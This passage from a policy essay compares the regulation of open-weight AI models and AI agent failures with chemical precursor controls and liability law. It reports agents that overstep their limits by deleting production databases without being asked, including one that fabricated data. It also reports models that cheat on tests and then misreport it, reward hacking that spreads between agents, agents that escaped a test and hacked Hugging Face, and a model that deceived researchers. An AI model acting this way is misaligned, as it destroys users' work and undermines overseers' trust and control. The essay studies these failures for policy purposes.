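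It used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. They range from tasks for people with some technical background to tasks for experts with a decade of experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. The second is the simulated company network that K3 later attacked.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
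|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, similar result | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, similar result | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, similar result | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Claude Sonnet 4.5, better result | More than 7 months |

In similar tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months, so it seems to have narrowed. But the estimate rests on two models, and the weaker of DeepSeek's two results lies outside the headline range. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so their true ability is probably a little higher than it measured. The comparison includes closed models only up to February 2026, so it leaves out Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI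 had seen. Open developers may need longer to match those.

K3 gives a first indication of how long the gap is. It completed the simulated network only three months after Mythos Preview did, but its average result was still far behind, so an attacker who needs a reliable tool would have to wait longer. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found K3 substantially more reliable on long attacks than the open models the company had tested before.

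Open models are also cheaper. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. DeepSeek's model is weaker, so many of those attempts would fail at the same step, but a criminal attacking hundreds of small companies may not mind.

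### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Because refusals are so easy to remove, some developers have tried to make models that never learn the dangerous skill. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, describes the best-known experiment. The researchers filtered out text that would help someone understand biological threats, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. These models knew much less about biological threats than models trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on unrelated subjects.

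The researchers then tried to undo the protection by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted this more than ten times better than models with earlier protections, some of which had failed after a few dozen rounds of training. But filtering didn't stop a model from using dangerous information it was given, so a filtered model can still use what it finds with a search engine or reads in papers that a user pastes in.

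In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering on a model about 400 times larger. It built Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further, and removed hacking material from the data and practice tasks. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to publish the new weights by 4 November.

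Moonshot's filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills only modestly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%, and the filtered version solved 81%. Filtering removed fewer than 10 of the 57 percentage points that the extra training would have added, so the filtered version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

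One reason may be that Moonshot started from K3, which had already learned whatever its original training data contained. A bigger reason is probably that hacking overlaps with programming far more than making a pathogen overlaps with ordinary knowledge. A model that can find and repair a subtle bug has learned most of what it needs to exploit one. Moonshot kept the general coding skills, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

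Filtering a model's training data resembles the European concentration limits on explosives precursors, which work when a weaker product is good enough for lawful buyers. In biology, a weaker model may be good enough, since few people need a chatbot that knows how to make a virus more dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* offers little guidance on programming. Judging by Moonshot's numbers, the programming skills that make a model useful appear to be nearly the same as those that make it dangerous.

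### Testing for the worst case

A developer can also imitate an attacker before releasing a model. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in more than five years. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in hacking, using practice hacking contests. They then measured what the copies could do.

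Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than they could with other open models. OpenAI treated these results as support for publishing the weights.

This is a much better test than checking whether a model refuses, because it measures what the model can still do once its refusals are removed. But the developer must guess how much money and skill an attacker will use, and the result covers only the methods known on the day of release. If somebody finds a better way to train or direct old models a year later, the weights will still be available.

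The standard can also weaken. OpenAI compared gpt-oss partly with existing open models, and Moonshot aimed not to exceed the best hacking ability already available. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, had scored 85.7% on the exploit test, so K3.1 Pro, at 81%, added little. Each such decision can be reasonable, but if one developer releases a slightly more capable model, the others can match it without breaking their own rule.

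### The dispute in Washington

The American argument over K3 was at first about alleged theft. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. According to Stout, Kratsios said that Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and had accessed banned Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

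By then Washington was also considering a ban on Chinese models, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. But the accusation of theft does not support a rule about dangerous capabilities. A ban on that basis would cover a stolen model even if it was harmless, but not a model developed without theft that could break into a hospital's computers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* even suggested that K3's weak hacking results were consistent with distillation.

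Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others answered on 24 July with an open letter defending open weights. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories argued that open models increase competition and let organisations keep their data to themselves. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can control weights after release and modified copies are difficult to trace. But they opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They wanted targeted laws against unlawful distillation rather than limits on the technique itself.

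Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs one, and James pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from that list. OpenAI then signed, and Xinhua counted 32 names. Days earlier, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism" and argued that free models discourage investment in better ones.

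Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, had the most direct grievance. It had disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so each account could look like it belonged to an ordinary busy customer.

Critics of the closed laboratories replied that those laboratories should secure their own services first. Stout argued that restricting open models would protect the laboratories from the consequences of weak security and give a few American firms a legal barrier against competitors. He is right that the alleged theft happened through a hosted model rather than through open weights, but that does not address the separate worry about what people can do with K3 now that they have it.

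In October the Chinese government proposed export controls of its own, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that find software flaws. ChinaTechNews reported that the draft cited possible attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems. A general model such as K3.1 Pro can do both, along with thousands of harmless tasks, so the reach of the controls would depend largely on how officials define a tool.

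### The free-speech objection

If Congress required a licence to publish the weights of a powerful model, the law could face a serious free-speech challenge, because publishing a file might count as speech. Controls on explosives precursors never faced such a challenge, because buying ammonium nitrate is not speech.

American courts considered a similar question in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which could include posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. A federal court ruled that source code is speech and that the licence requirement unlawfully restrained it. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court could rule again. In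 2000 another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers can read code, but nobody can learn what an author thinks by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. Defenders of open weights can reply that researchers study and discuss them, and that requiring a licence would let officials decide in advance who may publish. Courts have also allowed some limits on code. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A licence that depended on a model's tested ability to break into computers would probably survive a court challenge more easily than one that depended on what the model says about politics.

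Moonshot itself probably could not rely on the First Amendment, because it is a foreign company acting abroad, but Americans who want to download its models could. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it, because the law burdened the recipients' First Amendment rights.

Stout adds two obstacles in ordinary statutes. Export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can freely download. The emergency law that presidents use for sanctions has an exemption for "informational materials", which courts relied on to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

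Congress could get around both by passing a new law, as it later did with TikTok. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld that law, which required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. But the Court relied on TikTok's collection of data about Americans. People who run K3 on their own computers need not send any data to China, so the government would need a different justification.

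### Targeting conduct

Stout would not regulate the release of weights. He wants the companies that sell access to models to detect abuse, because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. He would treat complaints about unfair trade as trade disputes and drop export controls that don't work. He also wants open models to spread because defenders need them. A free model that checks messages for fraud might protect billions of devices, which a subscription at $200 a month can't do.

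The history of chemical controls supports his view that a national ban would be weak. An American ban on K3 would bind universities and companies that obey the law, but a hacker in another country could still download the model. American pharmacy limits had a similar defect, because imports from Mexico prevented most of the price rise the limits would have caused. A copy of K3 is far easier to smuggle than methamphetamine.

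The record also supports watching suppliers. The closures of rogue chemical companies in 1995 and 2007 reduced drug use more than most other measures, and a company that hosts models is well placed to notice an unusual customer. But this part of Stout's plan covers only hosted models. If a hacker runs K3 himself, only ordinary criminal law and the victim's own defences remain. Hackers the police can't reach may also be the most likely to run their own copy.

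A rule against distributing weights would not necessarily do better once they are public. Drug laboratories use up their ingredients, so the 1995 closure caused a shortage within weeks that users felt for months. But if every website deleted K3 tomorrow, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it forever, and any of them could easily post it again. A control on weights therefore has to apply before they are first published, whereas a control on precursors can still help if it starts late.

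### Export controls at the right points

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control when they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints, and only there. He begins with the Commerce Department's 12 June order requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

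The order shows how much power a government has over a hosted model, and how imprecise that power can be. American customers lost access because of a rule about foreigners. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, a measure that stops every lawful user along with the misusers is poorly targeted, whatever its effect on security.

For open-weight models, the useful points of control all come before publication. A developer needs a great many advanced chips, which export controls could restrict, and it may need outputs from a better model. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot got past existing US barriers at both points by using servers in Thailand and disguising its access to Fable. Fentanyl suppliers have used similar methods, such as false labels and a buyer in Guatemala. Putting Moonshot on an export blacklist now might make its next model harder to build, but as Stout notes, it would not stop an American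 from downloading K3.

Barriers of this kind can still slow a developer down. Stout cites a study that found a 2007 American rule on exports to China reduced imports of the restricted goods in the short term. Chinese firms then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Precursor laws similarly worked at first, and then drug producers adapted, though a new chip is much harder to develop than a new way to make methamphetamine.

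Models should be easier to control than chemicals in one respect. China has thousands of companies that can make fentanyl precursors, but only a few that can train a model like K3, and all of them answer to one government. If Beijing told them to hold back a model until it had passed certain tests, they would probably obey. Washington can't give that order, so, as with fentanyl, it would depend on Chinese officials who have their own interests, including the popularity of free Chinese models abroad. The October draft suggests that these officials worry about hacking, but they may care less about a model that helps hackers attack targets outside China.

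### Spending the lag on defence

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that a given AI ability gets cheaper over time. The first model with some dangerous ability may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but a couple of years later, a model with the same ability may run on a gaming chip. Controls meant to keep that ability from criminals would therefore have to cover more and more people. She compares this to a nuclear weapon that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

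She therefore doubts that governments can keep a given ability out of reach forever. But they can use the time between its first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. In that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could help power companies and hospitals to improve their security, build new defensive software and plan for recovery. To defend against biological attacks, they could stockpile protective equipment, prepare vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

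Toner supports some restrictions. She thinks it is valuable for leading companies to keep new models private for a while, and she supports limited efforts to lengthen the delay. She also wants better forecasts, because a government that expects an ability can start work before the first model has it. Moonshot's filtering fits this approach, although it only helps if other open developers do something similar.

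The main difficulty is speed. Suppose that every two months, half of the organisations still exposed to a weakness fix it. After ten months, the longest gap that AISI measured in 2025, about 3% are still exposed. After seven months it is 9%, and after four months 25%. Governments often take much longer than this to act, as they did with the Novichok listing and the American rule on ammonium nitrate. New legislation will usually arrive after the gap has closed, so the measures most likely to work are ones that agencies and companies can take under powers they already have.

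However, the record of chemical controls probably understates the value of a delay. When a methamphetamine shortage ended after a few months of high prices, users went back to buying the drug, and little had changed. Software flaws that people fix during a delay stay fixed, so the delay can have a permanent effect.

Under Toner's approach, input rules also still matter in some cases after weights are public. A poisoner with a downloaded model still needs chemicals, so governments could use the buffer to tighten controls on them. A hacker with the weights and enough computing power needs no such ingredient, and the remaining obstacle is the security of his target.

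Toner admits that this may not be enough. Progress could be so fast that several new threats arrive at once. Somebody could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and then there would be no buffer because attackers would already have the weights. Even with a long buffer, some machines in factories and hospitals would be at risk because their manufacturers have stopped issuing updates. The owners would have to replace these machines or take them off the network.

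## AI failures with no malicious user

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent (an AI model that can write and run programs) made by the company Replit. After nine days Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, and it then deleted the app's live database of business contacts. The agent later apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part", as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent had also produced fake data. Replit recovered the contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

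There is nobody to punish under a misuse rule in this case, because Lemkin had forbidden any changes and Replit gained nothing from wrecking a customer's work. The damage was a non-malicious failure, meaning unintended harm from an AI system. It was small and reversible, but a case from the following year did more harm and affected more people.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment, where mistakes should not matter. The agent was Cursor, a popular programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

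In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, the agent's single command erased the live database and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

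The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and he spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by the following Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Until then, PocketOS and its customers bore the loss, mostly in emergency work and disrupted business.

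Crane contacted lawyers, but Cursor's *Terms of Service* would probably not have helped him. Under a version from September 2026, a user who lets the tool run code without review accepts all the risks, including data loss. Crane does not say whether he had allowed this. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises such contracts, the terms in force from January 2026 make users solely responsible for evaluating and acting on the tool's code.

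When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible confession whatever happened inside it. The system's design explains more, because the rules against destructive commands were only text in the model's instructions, and Railway's software carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. Railway has since given customers 48 hours to undo any deletion made this way.

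A prosecutor would have to show that someone meant to do damage. Crane had let the agent work on his systems, and Cursor, Anthropic and Railway didn't want his data deleted. But each of the four could have prevented the loss. For example, Crane could have kept a recent backup elsewhere, and Railway could have limited what the token allowed. Any law that deals with such failures has to decide who should have prevented them.

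### How often agents misbehave

The project Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, which it presents in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. Of these, 622 involved destructive actions. The project rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and nearly four fifths as minor or negligible. An AI model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them. They also can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes another case.

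Tests can measure how often AI systems fail without a malicious user. Britain's AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on hacking exercises. All five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model that pursues a goal by unauthorised means in a test may cause harm when people rely on it for real work.

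In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. Part of it measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task, or the check on it, without doing what the user wanted. The company gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

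OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The scenarios probably encourage cheating more than normal work does, so these rates are not forecasts. But if an office's agents did 1,000 comparable tasks a week, the best model would still cheat about eight times and the worst 628 times.

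The model that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run also cheated least on ordinary tasks. A rule that kept very capable models off the market might push customers towards weaker agents that cause more accidents. Capability rules may work better against deliberate attacks than against accidents.

Some AI failures harm people who never chose to use AI. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed models hacking into real organisations during routine safety tests. Breaking into Hugging Face would be a crime if a person did it on purpose, but the testers had only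 given the agents a test to complete.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected every correct solution. Under the instructions, agents could not write code just to pass the test, and had to stop and report any problem they could not solve as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent might write code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

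Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a file with their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then varied the label while keeping the cheat the same. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer judged the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still contains a working method, and every honest solution had failed.

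Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied a cheat that the record had already marked as accepted.

He also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted a single cheater. Without warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would also raise the rate among neighbours, so the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence of cause.

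The results have limits. About 80% of the agents used the same OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The habit also didn't always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the networks.

Still, the study points to a difficulty with regulating models one at a time. The model's weights never changed, and a test of a single agent would have found a problem rate of 7%. The customer's own system raised the rate to 94% by accepting any code that passed a faulty check. The customer can also apply the cheapest remedy. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which a company can arrange without changing the model.

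### The model OpenAI held back

Developers can also withhold a model that behaves badly in testing. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the company expected a major improvement, particularly on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026).

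Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. This does not prove that the delay fixed the earlier model's faults, because cheating on tasks is different from deceiving researchers, but the drawbacks of waiting were modest.

OpenAI did this without a law against misaligned models. It set the standard, ran the tests and decided whether the model had passed. A misuse rule would not make a competitor do the same, just as it would not make one adopt account bans or identity checks.

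### West and Beirut

Governments faced the same two dangers with ammonium nitrate. Bombers use the fertiliser, and it can also explode in a fire with no bomber involved. On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, that stored ammonium nitrate in wooden bins inside a wooden building without sprinklers. Roughly 20 minutes later, about 30 tons of it exploded, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders, and injuring more than 260.

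The explosion at West may not have been entirely accidental. The US Chemical Safety Board could not establish what started the fire. In May 2016 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) concluded that someone had set it deliberately, and offered a $50,000 reward. Some fire scientists doubted this conclusion because the ATF reached it largely by ruling out other causes. Ten years after the explosion, nobody had faced charges.

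Safety rules could have helped whether an arsonist or a bad wire started the fire, because a fire-resistant building with sprinklers would have made the fire less likely to reach the fertiliser. A law against arson would have helped only against an arsonist who feared arrest.

The Beirut port explosion is a clearer case of neglect. In 2014 port officials unloaded about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate from an unseaworthy ship and put it in a warehouse, where fireworks were later stored as well. Customs officers wrote to judges several times asking to get rid of it. On 4 August 2020 a fire set off the ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed more than 200 people, injured thousands and caused physical damage that the World Bank estimated at $3.8 billion to $4.6 billion.

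The FBI estimated that only about 550 tonnes had exploded, which led to suspicions that someone had stolen much of the rest. The warehouse may therefore have been both a fire hazard and a source of material for bombs. The two kinds of rule impose different requirements on a site like this.

| | Rules against accidents | Rules against theft and bombing |
|---|---|---|
| The building | Fire-resistant materials, ventilation, sprinklers for large stocks | Fences, locks, alarms |
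| The stock | Kept apart from fuel and anything else that burns | Counted, so that someone notices a theft |
| The staff | Trained to handle the chemical and respond to a fire | Checked for links to terrorism |
| The authorities | Firefighters and local planners know what is there | A security agency knows, and hears about losses |

A site can meet security rules against theft and still fail safety rules against accidents. For example, a locked warehouse full of fertiliser and fireworks would be hard to rob but very dangerous to live near. The two sets of rules can also conflict, because firefighters and neighbours need information about a site that security officials would prefer to keep from thieves.

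West had problems with both security and accident prevention. The company had told state and local officials that it stored as much as 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but had not reported the stock to the Department of Homeland Security, which required reports for 400 pounds or more. The main federal programmes for preventing chemical accidents did not list ammonium nitrate. Industry groups later cited the arson finding when they asked the government to reconsider a broader accident-prevention rule prompted by the blast, and in 2019 the government withdrew much of that rule.

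Limiting what an AI agent can destroy is the equivalent of building fire-resistant walls. Railway's 48-hour undo would have protected Crane from a hacker, a careless employee or a malfunctioning agent. Such a measure does not require anyone to predict what a model will do or find out what its user wants.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Defenders of misuse rules can look to ordinary liability law to compensate victims of accidents. It lets people sue for harm that nobody intended, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful. So the main question is whether misuse rules and liability together are enough without rules on capabilities and inputs.

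In a 1984 paper, Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks and precautions. It also tends to cost less, because courts get involved only after harm, while inspectors have to visit safe and unsafe companies alike. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit.

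Suppose a startup with $2 million in assets sells an AI agent that controls equipment in chemical plants. The agent has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs the neighbours $50 million. An independent system that checks the agent's commands would cost $100,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $500,000 a year to $100,000, a reduction worth four times the system's cost.

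But the startup can't lose more than it owns. With or without the system, an accident would cost it $2 million and then bankruptcy. The system therefore reduces its expected liability by only 0.8% of $2 million, or $16,000 a year, and the startup saves money by doing without it. In general, such a company takes a precaution when

(p₀ − p₁) × q × min(A, H) > c

Here p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without and with the precaution, q is the chance that victims win compensation, A is the company's assets, H is the harm and c is the cost of the precaution. If victims always win, the startup would buy the system only if its assets exceeded $12.5 million. If they win half the time, the threshold rises to $25 million. The formula resembles Becker's condition for deterring criminals, except that bankruptcy limits the penalty.

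The company at West had $1 million of liability insurance, and the Chemical Safety Board put insured losses from the explosion at about $230 million. Victims also sued the fertiliser's manufacturers, which had more money, and many of those claims were settled. In 2023, a London court held the company linked to the Beirut cargo liable and awarded victims more than £800,000, but the company appeared to be a shell. Neither company had much financial reason to worry about the full damage.

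AI companies vary widely on these conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for a deleted database thousands of times over, and they know far more about their models than any regulator does. A startup that builds an agent on a model may have almost no assets. A hobbyist who modifies an open-weight model and posts it online may have even fewer, and victims may never identify him. Even the largest laboratory's assets might not cover the damages from a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

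A regulator could order the startup to install the checking system, and the order would work regardless of the startup's assets. But the regulator would need to know that the system is worth its cost. If it actually cost $600,000 a year, the order would waste money, and a regulator who had never run such an agent might not notice. Because AI changes every few months, this risk of error is a serious objection to detailed technical rules.

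### Negligence, strict liability and the small print

Courts mainly use two standards for accidents. One is negligence, under which the victim must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand put the test in terms of costs: a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The startup would be negligent under this test because it declined to spend $100,000 to prevent $400,000 of harm.

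Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it has a reason to do less of the dangerous activity as well as to take precautions. Neither strict liability nor negligence solves the problem of a company that doesn't have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. In the example, a company would buy the system under negligence if it had more than $10 million, because a careful company would owe nothing. Under strict liability, it would need the $12.5 million calculated above.

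In a negligence case involving an AI agent, the hard part is deciding what counts as reasonable care. Public tests may help. If they showed that a model cheated in most runs, a company that gave it the power to delete a hospital's records would have trouble defending that choice. PocketOS would be a much harder case, because Crane was using a leading model and had written safety rules for it, and each of the four parties could blame the other three.

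Courts have started to apply existing law to AI. The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026) describes two examples. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong advice from its chatbot, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case over a teenager's death, an American federal judge treated a chatbot as a product and let claims for negligence and wrongful death go ahead. The judge did not decide whether the company was liable.

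Contracts weaken these protections. AI companies usually offer their services "as is" and cap their liability, and Anthropic's cap depends partly on the fees a user has paid. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial and the parties could have covered the risk in a contract. A business that loses data because of an AI agent may therefore receive little compensation.

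A contract that leaves the loss with the customer can make economic sense if the customer can prevent that loss most cheaply, for example by keeping a separate backup. The contract then encourages the right precaution. That argument fails for outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the cost of OpenAI's testing, and a driver with a lost booking had not read Cursor's terms. Outsiders can still sue, but there is little precedent for what they could win or from whom. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes the legal risk from rogue agents as uncertain.

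### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has tried to reduce this uncertainty. It dropped a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. The new directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after the 2026 deadline.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a provider's servers. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer must pay even if it was not careless. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively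 difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right.

Manufacturers can't use their terms of service to escape this liability, and they remain responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control. However, a manufacturer can usually avoid paying by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This may become a common defence for AI companies when their models behave in ways they didn't expect.

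The directive would not have helped PocketOS. Only individuals can claim, and the damage must be death, injury, harm to property or the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. The directive could therefore cover an agent that destroyed a family's photographs, but not a rental firm's bookings. Free open-source software is also exempt if its developer supplies it non-commercially, although a company that builds it into a product is liable for that product.

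Courts will also have to decide what counts as a defect in a product that behaves differently from one run to the next. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Nobody can expect an agent to make no mistakes, but it is unclear whether a court would call a model defective for cheating in 0.8% or 8% of test runs.

Safety regulation makes it easier to prove that a product was defective, because the court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A rule that AI agents must ask for confirmation before deleting a person's files would therefore also help victims sue. Liability and product rules support each other in this way. In a country that has only liability, courts have to work out the safety standard case by case, after accidents have happened.

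### Why insurers can cover some failures and not others

For ordinary failures, the case against special rules for AI models is good. Most incidents that users report cause little or no lasting damage. Replit and Railway recovered their customers' data, and Railway closed the gap in its system within days, much faster than a legislature could have acted. The companies had reputations to protect, and the most useful fixes were to backups and passwords, not models.

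Insurance could extend this incentive to companies with few assets. If the law required the startup in the example to insure itself for the full $50 million, a fair premium would be about $500,000 a year without the checking system and $100,000 with it. The startup would save $400,000 on its premium by spending $100,000 on the system. American boiler insurers encouraged safety in the nineteenth century by sending inspectors to check customers' boilers, because explosions cost the insurers money.

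But the insurer must be able to see the precaution, and the startup must be required to buy insurance. A startup that can lose only $2 million would not choose to pay $500,000 a year to protect strangers from a $50 million accident. Most countries require insurance for cars but not for AI agents.

It is also unclear which existing insurance policies apply. Salangsang (2026) uses the PocketOS case to raise this question in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* A property policy may require physical damage, and a cyber policy may require an attack or a security failure, so neither might cover an authorised agent deleting a database. Some insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors, while others have moved to limit it. Since January 2026, a widely used set of American policy forms has included optional exclusions for generative AI.

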